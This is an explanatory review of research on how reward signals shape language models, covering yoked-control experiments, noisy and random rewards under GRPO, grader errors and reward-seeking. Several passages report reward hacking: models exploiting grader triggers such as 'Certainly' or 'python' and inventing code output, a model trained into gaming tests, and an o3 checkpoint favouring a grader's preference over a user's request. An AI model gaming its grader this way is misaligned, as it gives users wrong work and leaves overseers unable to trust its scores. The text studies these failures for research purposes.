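The copies played a text game in which they chose A or B twice. They all came from a model that Schulz had already trained to answer B, then A. In each pair, one copy earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 when it gave this answer and 0.1 otherwise. The other copy, which was yoked to it, received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Choosing B first also subtracted 0.2 from either copy's reward, to represent the effort of pressing a panel. Each copy played 512 games over 64 updates, while also practising a second game whose correct answer was A, then B.

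The twins soon behaved differently. Across eight pairs, the copies with control answered B and then A in 99% of games, while the yoked copies did so in 15%. The yoked copies mostly chose A twice, which avoided the penalty, much as the yoked dogs had stopped pressing their panels.

Schulz then trained each copy on a new version of the game with the letters X and Y, separately for each of the four possible answer sequences. The copies kept only their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Schulz cleared their prompts, reset the training procedure's running statistics, and put the weights on a common scale without changing the copies' answers.

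Schulz measured a copy's gain as its average performance during the new training minus its performance at the start. Performance was expected reward minus expected cost, and one point is 0.01 of reward. The copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their yoked twins and did better in all eight pairs. Both kinds of copy were close to the maximum after 16 updates, so control affected how fast they learned but not their final performance.

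Part of this advantage could have come from earlier practice with the rewarded sequence, since the difference was largest, at 5.39 points, when the new task rewarded the same pattern. But when the new task rewarded giving the same answer twice, the copies with control started with a lower probability of giving the right sequence, by 2.36 points for one repeated answer and 0.88 points for the other. After four updates, they were ahead by 9.66 and 12.21 points.

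The table shows the replications, and a comparison with reference copies that practised only the second game and did no reward learning.

| Comparison | Difference in gain (points) | 95% interval | Positive in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control minus yoked, first experiment | 4.02 | 2.76 to 5.16 | 8 of 8 pairs |
| Control minus yoked, eight new starting models | 3.02 | 2.47 to 3.57 | 8 of 8 models |
| Control minus yoked, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.90 | 2.29 to 5.51 | 4 of 4 models |
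| Control minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 | 8 of 8 models |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 | 6 of 8 models |

The advantage did not replicate well when the new task reversed the rewarded pattern. In the first eight pairs, it was at least 3.27 points on every target. With the new starting models, it was only 0.61 points on the reversed pattern, and the interval included zero. All the copies had kept practising that reversed sequence in the second game, so they had less to learn.

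### A benefit, or the absence of harm?

The yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies, so they showed little sign of harm from lacking control. Nearly all of the difference between them and the copies with control therefore came from a benefit of having control. Schulz notes that the yoked copies did learn to avoid the cost, which was useful. That may have hidden a small harm from their uninformative rewards.

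The dogs with control did as well as the untreated dogs, while the yoked dogs did far worse. In the language model, the copies with control did better than both the yoked and the untreated copies, which matched each other. The revised account of the dogs partly fits this result, since it also emphasizes what the learner with control learns. But its mechanism is the suppression of a stress response, which the copies don't have, and it doesn't explain why control should leave a learner better off than no training at all. Schulz leaves open whether animals also show this kind of gain.

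### Did practice make the difference?

The copies with control gave the same answer in almost every game, so they practised it far more than their twins. To measure the effect of practice, Schulz trained further copies, called matched clones, to imitate the answers that the copies with control had given. The clones saw these answers in the same order but received no rewards. They gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control. Practice alone could therefore explain most of the benefit in the first experiment.

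In the second experiment, Schulz removed this difference by writing all the answers in advance. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order. Each update used eight games, of which two had the answer "B, then A" and exactly two earned a reward of 1. For one copy, the rewards always went to the two games with that answer, while for the other they went to two games chosen without regard to the answers. Neither copy chose its answers, but the first still had control in the sense of contingency.

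The training rule compares each game's reward with the average of the other seven. A rewarded game gets a weight of 1 − 1/7, or 6/7, which makes its answer more likely. An unrewarded game gets 0 − 2/7, which makes its answer less likely. In the copy with control, both games answered B, then A get a weight of 6/7 in every update. In the twin, each game has a one in four chance of a reward, so its average weight is

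1/4 × 6/7 − 3/4 × 2/7 = 0.

As in the earlier policy-gradient examples, the twin's uncontrolled rewards favour no answer on average.

The new task was also less like the old one. It had three possible answers, three turns, a new format and new letters, and the copies learned it from correct examples instead of rewards. Over the first eight updates, the copies with control gained 8.67 points more in the probability of getting the whole sequence right, with a 95% interval from 7.71 to 9.45. They did better in all 16 pairs. The 8.67 points can't be compared with the 4.02 points in the first experiment, because that experiment used a different task, measure and training period.

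The second experiment is the better evidence that contingency matters, but all 16 pairs came from one starting model. The copies with control also began the new task 2.92 points ahead. Schulz subtracted this lead, but a higher starting probability can itself speed up later progress. Because the comparison included no reference copies, it can't show whether contingent rewards helped one copy or random rewards held back the other.

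### Predicting who will learn faster

For the first experiment, Schulz could forecast the difference between twins before either began the new task. The forecast used a simplified stand-in for each twin, consisting of the probability it currently gave to each answer and how much those probabilities would change if training changed the weights slightly. Twins that give the same answers can still differ in how their probabilities would change. For example, the same small training step might raise the probability of the right answer by two percentage points in one twin and three in the other.

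Schulz ran the new task's 32 updates on the stand-ins and saved the predictions. The predicted advantage of control was 3.08 to 5.39 points across the four targets, and the actual advantage was 3.27 to 5.39. When both twins' stand-ins kept their own starting answers but shared the original model's responsiveness to training, the predicted advantage fell to between −1.44 and 0.38 points. When the twins' responsiveness was swapped, the predicted advantage reversed. Control had therefore made the answers easier to change through training, and a test of the copies' current answers would not have revealed this.

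The forecast shows where the advantage lies, but not how reward learning produces it. Schulz suggests that training may only need to push a model's answers consistently in one direction. In the second experiment, the rewards pushed the copy with control towards the same sequence every time, while its twin's rewards pushed in random directions. The matched clones received no rewards but were also pushed consistently, and they gained almost as much as the copies with control. If consistency is enough, ordinary training on correct examples should produce the same benefit, and control over reward would be only one way to get it.

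The evidence also comes from two small models playing button games. Training changed only 37.7 million parameters, in the last four of the smaller model's 28 layers, and it rewarded a rule the model already followed. Random rewards may be more disruptive when they compete with an established rule than when the model has no rule. Schulz suggests repeating the experiment with larger models, longer training and rules the model doesn't yet follow, and testing whether rewards that depend only partly on the model's answers, as with a noisy grader, give a smaller benefit.

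### Learning from another agent's actions

An agent can also lack control over which actions it learns from. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. One agent played while the other was passive, and both learned from the player's moves and rewards in the same order, using the same form of Q-learning with a deep neural network. The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that had been sufficient for its partner.

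The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar values to other actions. After 100 million steps, they gave their highest values to different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. An active agent that overvalues an action soon tries it and corrects its estimate, but a passive agent can go on overvaluing the action because the active agent rarely takes it.

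Several tests support this explanation. When the active agent acted more randomly, and so tried more of the alternatives, the passive agent did better relative to it. The gap between the two agents also shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own actions, and it disappeared at 50%. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

In a more striking version, Ostrovski and colleagues copied an agent partway through its training, froze the original, and trained the copy on games the original played. Although the copy started with the same weights and therefore the same skill, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

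These passive agents lacked something different from what Schulz's yoked copies lacked. The rewards in their data depended on the recorded actions, so the data contained information about what worked, but the agents couldn't test their own preferences. In Schulz's second experiment, neither copy could test its own preferences, and the contingency between answers and rewards still made a difference. Ostrovski and colleagues measured performance on the same game, so their experiments don't show whether a passive agent would be slower to learn a new one.

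### Long training can make learning slower

Most research on plasticity concerns its loss after long training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) for each language, then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its errors fell.

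The two smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model did so after the seventh. The largest model's ability to learn Vietnamese improved by more than 1.5% before it also began to decline. Larger models therefore kept their plasticity longer, but not indefinitely. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a loss of plasticity when the mixture of languages stayed the same, so it can happen without abrupt changes of task.

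Earlier studies found that models lost the most plasticity when the relation between inputs and targets kept changing. Rewards unrelated to a model's answers, like those given to Schulz's yoked copies, create a similar situation. Schulz found little harm, but the copies had trained for only 64 updates on a very simple game, whereas a single cycle of languages took about 76,000 updates. A lack of control might still reduce plasticity over much longer training.

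*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models that learned more from fine-tuning sometimes also lost more of their earlier abilities. It compared models trained with different amounts of weight decay, a method that keeps shrinking the weights during training. Schulz's tests measured how quickly the copies learned the new task, but not how much they forgot.

### Are any machines helpless?

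Some researchers have described machines as helpless, anxious or addicted. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them. They set three requirements for treating such a state as a model of a human one:

- *Cause*: the study compares the machine with an identical copy that did not have the same experience.
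- *Alternatives*: the study rules out explanations that don't involve a process shared with people.
- *Correspondence*: the results match one theory of the human process and not its rivals.

Eleven studies fully met the first requirement and 25 partly met it. No study met the third. Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on many descriptions of learned helplessness, so it may only be continuing a familiar kind of text. For language models, this is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, and none of the studies of machines trained on text tested it.

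Schulz and Scheuber examined a published result in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation exercise. They asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the size and direction of both changes. GPT-4's answers therefore don't show whether it was in an anxious state or accurately predicting what an anxious person would write.

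One study in the audit reported learned helplessness in agents that stopped acting when trapped among punishing outcomes. It compared them with agents of other designs rather than with identical agents that had never been trapped, so the trap may not have caused them to stop acting.

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) provides even weaker evidence. It uses helplessness as an analogy for a language model's refusals in a single 86-turn conversation, in which the model analysed other companies but repeatedly declined to assess its own provider. Lee makes no causal claim, but suggests that training gave low rewards for answering such questions. If so, the analogy fits poorly, because the model could get more reward by refusing, whereas nothing a yoked dog did could improve its outcome.

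The audit also covers Schulz's own experiment on language models, and classes its result as untested against the text explanation. The experiment lacked a "told copy", which reads a description of the training but doesn't go through it. If that copy also learned the new task faster, the description alone could produce the effect. Schulz is an author of both papers. Two language models rated the studies and no human checked the ratings, though each one cites a passage that readers can look up. Even if a told copy showed no effect, the experiment wouldn't show machine helplessness, because the yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards.

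## What do random and noisy rewards teach a language model?

Rewards unrelated to their answers had little effect on how fast Schulz's yoked copies learned later, but other language models have responded very differently. One mathematics model's test score rose by more than 20 points when coin tosses decided its rewards, and researchers still disagree about why. Less extreme mismatches between answers and rewards are common because the programs that grade language models during training make mistakes.

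### Training on answers that a program can score

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model answers a problem and a program checks the answer. For mathematics, the program usually compares the final answer with a stored one, and for code, it runs tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit the model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing this approach. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

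GRPO is a policy-gradient method that takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers, for example eight, to one prompt.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward.
3. Each answer's advantage is (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The update makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

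If two of the eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

A rule called clipping limits how far step 4 can go. It uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. With a common setting, a positive advantage stops raising the token's probability once the ratio passes 1.2, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8. In symbols, the update maximises

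min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where A is the answer's advantage and clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. The ratio starts at 1, so clipping matters only when the model takes several training steps on the same answers.

### Prompts with no learning signal

If all eight answers to a prompt are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

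A model learns most from a prompt when it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If it succeeds with probability p, its reward has variance p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5.

| Success rate | Reward variance | Standard deviation | Chance that eight answers all get the same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 92% |

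Success rates of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 give the same figures. The variance also measures how strongly a prompt trains the model. If one parameter sets p, as in the earlier lever example, the average update with the group mean as a baseline is p(1 − p) for a large group. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the average update to √(p(1 − p)). The update is still largest when p is one half, but very easy and very hard prompts get relatively more weight. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, call this a difficulty bias. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and another, DAPO, discards groups whose rewards are all the same.

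### A large gain from coin tosses

Random rewards rarely give every response in a group the same score, so they usually produce updates. As an earlier section showed, those updates should cancel on average. However, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

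During training on random or otherwise faulty rewards, the share of the model's solutions that used Python-like code, which it could not run, rose from 65% to more than 90%. Solutions with such code were also more often correct. Models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families often failed to gain from the same rewards, and Gupta and Joshi note that some got worse. Most of Qwen's gain also disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

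### How clipping could favour common behaviour

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With random rewards, each token is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage. While the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, so the probability tends to fall back. Below 0.8, it removes the downward pushes, so the probability tends to recover.

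In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give two examples of how clipping affects a token's probability. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping tends to keep it near 0.5. A token that starts at 0.85 can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, but it can't exceed its upper limit of 1.02 because no probability can be greater than 1. Clipping can therefore push this token's probability up but never down. Over many updates, behaviour that was already common should become more common.

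On this account, the random rewards made Qwen write code more often, which happened to help, but taught it nothing about mathematics. In the Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, reports that a test without clipping supported this explanation. He adds that the effect depends on the model's common habits being good ones, which would explain why most other models don't benefit.

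### Does clipping explain the gain?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on random rewards and got the opposite result. Runs without clipping often improved on MATH-500, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This is weaker evidence than the training runs because it compares only the sizes of the two parts, not their directions. With random rewards, the ordinary part has no consistent direction, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A part one seventeenth as large that always had the same direction would reach an equal total after about 300 updates.

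Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping mainly lowers entropy, which here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers, and gives the model no useful signal by itself. In their experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case. Concentrating probability on fewer answers helps only if those answers tend to be right. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

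Their own explanation, the reward-misalignment model, starts with the credit that right answers lose when rewards are random. In a group of 16 answers with n right, a perfect grader gives the right answers rewards that exceed the group mean by a total of n(16 − n)/16. Random rewards remove all of this total on average, and the amount removed has a variance of n(16 − n)/64.

| Right answers out of 16 | Total credit from a perfect grader | Average loss with random rewards | Standard deviation of the loss |
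|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

A model that is usually right therefore loses less, and its training should be steadier. Chen and colleagues also proved that when most answers are right, less of the damage comes from groups where rewards for wrong answers outnumber missed rewards for right ones. They argue that this makes stronger models more likely to improve. Consistent with this, a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs gained from random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much.

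But the average loss in each row equals all the credit a perfect grader would have given. The model explains why random rewards do less damage to a strong language model, but it includes nothing that would make the language model better.

### Were the test questions in the training data?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test, so they gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, which came out after the model.

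The researchers then wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen on problems with 5 or 10 steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. If general mathematical strength were enough for a model to benefit from random rewards, Qwen should have benefited here too.

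Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found signs inside Qwen that it was recalling memorized answers. As training on incorrect rewards continued, Qwen became more confident of the memorized MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both the answers and the full text. The researchers traced the effect to particular middle layers of Qwen, and they could raise or lower its performance on the contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening the signals of certain units.

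Some of the gain may simply reflect the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's usual chat format lowered its starting score, and much of its apparent improvement only brought it back to the score it got without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the same model's performance by 19.4% without any training.

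Lambert argues that Qwen can't only be reciting stored answers, because it still solves familiar test problems when their numbers change, though it may have trained on close variants. Chen and colleagues argue against memorization by pointing to a Llama model that gained from random rewards and a small, possibly contaminated Qwen model that didn't. But they also say that the Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so its gain doesn't rule out memorization. Wu's results on arithmetic problems don't rule out Chen's account either, because it predicts little benefit when a model finds the problems hard. A better test would give random rewards to a model that already does well on problems it can't have seen.

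Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing any new training method on several model families and comparing it with training on random rewards.

### What a faulty grader does to the signal

Most real graders are informative but imperfect. Suppose a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability f, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right answer with probability g, the false-negative rate. Then

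P(reward given a right answer) = 1 − g

P(reward given a wrong answer) = f

reward gap = 1 − f − g.

The gap is the contingency between answering correctly and getting a reward. With f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, right answers earn a reward 90% of the time and wrong ones 20%, a gap of 0.7. When f + g = 1, right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward, as at the coin-flip lever. When f + g is greater than 1, wrong answers earn a reward more often than right ones.

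If the group mean is the only adjustment, the average update shrinks by exactly the factor 1 − f − g. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes this, because grading errors also affect how much the rewards vary. El Mansouri and colleagues give the factor as

(1 − f − g) × (true standard deviation / noisy standard deviation).

For f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, this is 0.70 when the model is right half the time, 0.56 when it is right 90% of the time, and 0.23 at 99%. The same grader therefore interferes more with learning as the model improves. Grading errors can also cause updates when there should be none. If a model always solves a problem but the grader rejects 10% of right answers, 57% of groups of eight answers will contain both rewards and rejections, and the model will learn from differences caused only by grading errors.

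Actual graders differ widely in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, a gap of about 0.9 between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. A language model used as a grader rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.5.

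### How much noise is too much?

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyses GRPO with random grading errors and predicts that the model learns when 1 − f − g is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets steadily worse when it is negative. In experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model writing Python code also went from improving to getting worse as this value fell below zero.

Their analysis also implies that any positive gap eventually leads to perfect accuracy, so noise affects only the speed of learning, though the delay can be long. With a perfect grader, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, so cutting it tenfold means multiplying the training time by about three. If the grader rejects some right answers, the error rate falls in proportion to 1/t, and the same reduction means multiplying the training time by ten.

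Two training setups with the same gap can give very different results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed the results of code tests at random. Gupta and Joshi report a 2025 experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a share of mathematics questions.

| Experiment | Errors | Reward gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 20% of groups reversed | 0.6 | Within 1 point of a perfect grader |
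| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 30% of groups reversed | 0.4 | 2 points lower |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 40% of groups reversed | 0.2 | Much lower |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 40% of questions reversed | 0.2 | 72.0%, against 75.9% with a perfect grader |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 50% of questions reversed | 0 | No learning |
| Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 30% of questions reversed | 0.4 | Collapse |
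| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Mostly false negatives | 0.3 | 16.0%, against 20.8% with a perfect grader |
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Mostly false positives | 0.3 | 14.6% |

Plesner and colleagues explain why reversing every reward in a group does little harm. The reversal changes the sign of each advantage but not its size. If it happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the true one, so it has the correct sign as long as p is below one half.

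Grading errors made separately on each answer seem to do more harm than errors that reverse a whole group. At 10% noise, whole-group errors reverse every grade in 10% of groups, while separate errors reverse at least one grade in 57% of groups of eight. In Plesner's experiments at this noise level, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.891 with whole-group errors and 0.864 with separate errors, compared with 0.900 with a perfect grader. Only two runs tested separate errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

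Noise can also lower the final accuracy if training penalizes the model for moving away from its original version. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that the model then stops improving sooner, because noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty. In their experiments, the drop in accuracy varied widely between models. At a gap of 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on mathematics problems, while Qwen3-4B lost 27.

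### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

The rates f and g describe a grader fully only if its errors are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals using graders that made consistent errors. When the grader rejected correct answers written in a certain mathematical format, the models stopped using that format and then learned the task with a slight delay.

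Consistent false positives did more harm. When the grader accepted answers that were close but wrong, f rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then got a reward, so most groups had no learning signal and accuracy stopped improving. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect grader. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models had learned to write code and invent its output, and they got the same reward whether the invented output was right or wrong. In Shao's experiments, answers had improved as models wrote more code, but here code replaced arithmetic that had worked.

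A low error rate before training is therefore little reassurance. A trigger may be rare at first, but every reward for using it makes it more common and raises f. Egashira and colleagues found that collapse could follow even from a very low initial false-positive rate. The models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Language models used as judges have faults of this kind. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a judge tended to approve answers containing a phrase that only introduced reasoning. After training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment in the survey, judges at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while those at least 92% accurate improved it. Plesner and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter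 judge, compared with 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, though they ran each only once.

### Wrong answer keys

Even a grader that works perfectly will reward wrong answers if its answer key is wrong. Shao and colleagues had also found large gains from training on wrong answers that Qwen had produced. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those answers and found that 16.4% were right. When they removed these and trained a model on the rest, it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on a correct key. Smaller shares of wrong answers did less damage. When 10% of the key was wrong, scores fell by an average of 1.5 points across several tests.

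When every answer in the key is wrong, right answers never earn a reward, so the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is zero or negative. The model still did better with one attempt per problem than it had before training, scoring about the same as a model rewarded just for putting an answer in the required box. The gap doesn't measure what a reward can teach about format. Training with keys made of random numbers, which the model rarely matched, left it worse than before.

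Zhu and Kang found a similar drop in performance from human mistakes in the training data. They corrected 62% of a sample of 600 database questions, and models trained on the original versions scored 5% to 12% lower than those trained on the corrected ones.

### Which corrections work?

If f and g are known, a simple formula removes the bias from each reward:

corrected reward = (reward − f) / (1 − f − g).

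The reward for a right answer then averages (1 − g − f) / (1 − f − g) = 1, and the reward for a wrong one averages 0. But the formula has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels f and dividing by the standard deviation cancels 1 − f − g. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without grading errors. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the formula works there unchanged. The table shows their results with Dr. GRPO on grade-school mathematics. With a perfect grader, Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.7%.

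| f | g | Reward gap | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/(1 − f − g). This restores the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for changing the model, but it also amplifies the noise by the same factor. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the corrected Llama model beat the one with a perfect grader because the correction improves generalisation, but the stronger reward term may have helped by itself.

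With real judges, whose error rates the researchers had to estimate, the gains on these problems ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points in Dr. GRPO. Some of these gains may be due to chance. In ordinary GRPO, the simple formula should give the same result as no correction, but with one judge it scored 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for no correction. Differences between runs may therefore be as large as several of the reported gains.

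These corrections assume that errors are random. Zhu and Kang found that one such method failed on answer keys that contained errors, even when given the true error rates. They also found that five modified versions of GRPO did no better than the original when half the key was wrong, and that only correcting the key helped.

Better graders can help, though often by less than their accuracy would suggest. One system in Gupta and Joshi's survey uses a small language model to review only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. The added review gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%. In another experiment, retraining judges to reject known tricks prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found phrases that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

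Occasional access to a perfect grader also helps. In Egashira's experiments, using one every tenth step meant that learning was delayed rather than stuck at a plateau. Preventing collapse required using one every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger.

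## Do trained models follow habits or pursue reward?

Egashira's models learned to write "Certainly" when a faulty grader accepted any answer containing the word. They may have learned just a habit of writing it, or a broader tendency to work out what a grader will accept and supply it. The broader tendency is reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they should score well with whatever assigns the reward. The habit and reward-seeking earn the same reward while the grader stays the same, so training scores can't show which one the models learned.

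### Can reward become a goal?

The policy-gradient update is one reason to expect trained models to follow habits. The reward sets the size and direction of each change to the parameters, but it isn't an input to the policy, which can improve without representing reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued similarly in 2022 that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and doesn't have to become the trained agent's goal.

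Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern trash. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it still has no history of acting to get the button pressed. It may even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to care about the button instead of the trash.

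The argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, a family that includes GRPO. Turner expected similar results, though less confidently, for model-based methods except for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume it tries every action often enough, which no real-world agent can do.

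Critics replied that training selects for policies that get reward. Once an agent understands its situation, it gets more reward by choosing whatever will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, wherever the two differ. Turner answered that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that heads for red objects does just as well as one that wants reward. But the critics pointed out that this defence works only if reward matches the task perfectly during training, and real graders make mistakes. When a grader accepts a wrong answer, a model that aims to satisfy the grader can get more reward than one that aims to be right.

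The two positions are closer than they seem. If reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, it could strengthen thoughts about what the grader will accept. In 2025 Turner added that the original argument had overlooked pretraining. Pretraining data includes text about rewards and graders, so a language model may already produce such thoughts when reinforcement learning begins, and training may then strengthen them.

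The 2025 paper *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* showed that training can strengthen a way of thinking even when every answer is good. The researchers instructed a model to game the tests in coding problems, discarded all the answers that did so, and fine-tuned the model on the honest answers without the instruction. The model then gamed tests more often than before. The reasoning that came with its honest answers had dwelt on gaming the tests, and the model learned from that reasoning too. The model was trained to imitate selected answers rather than by reinforcement learning, but the result fits Turner's account of what training strengthens and shows how thoughts about reward could become more common.

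Training might also favour several motivations closely related to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take these just as seriously, and that they carry different risks.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One can test whether a model tries to satisfy its grader by changing what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* with four checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3. All came from a single reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

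Putting the grader's preference in the prompt gives mixed results. In one case, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. In other cases, models identified the stated preference as a test and gave the answer they inferred the testers wanted.

Højmark and colleagues therefore planted the belief through further training:

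1. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code. For example, the grader might favour list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, over for-loops.
2. It wrote a matching set in which another party, such as users, prefers the opposite style.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the checkpoint on both sets, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
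4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, with no mention of these preferences, and counted how often each style appeared.

The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't − rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't.

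The gap is positive for a model that sides with the grader, negative for one that sides with users, and zero for one that always writes code in the same style.

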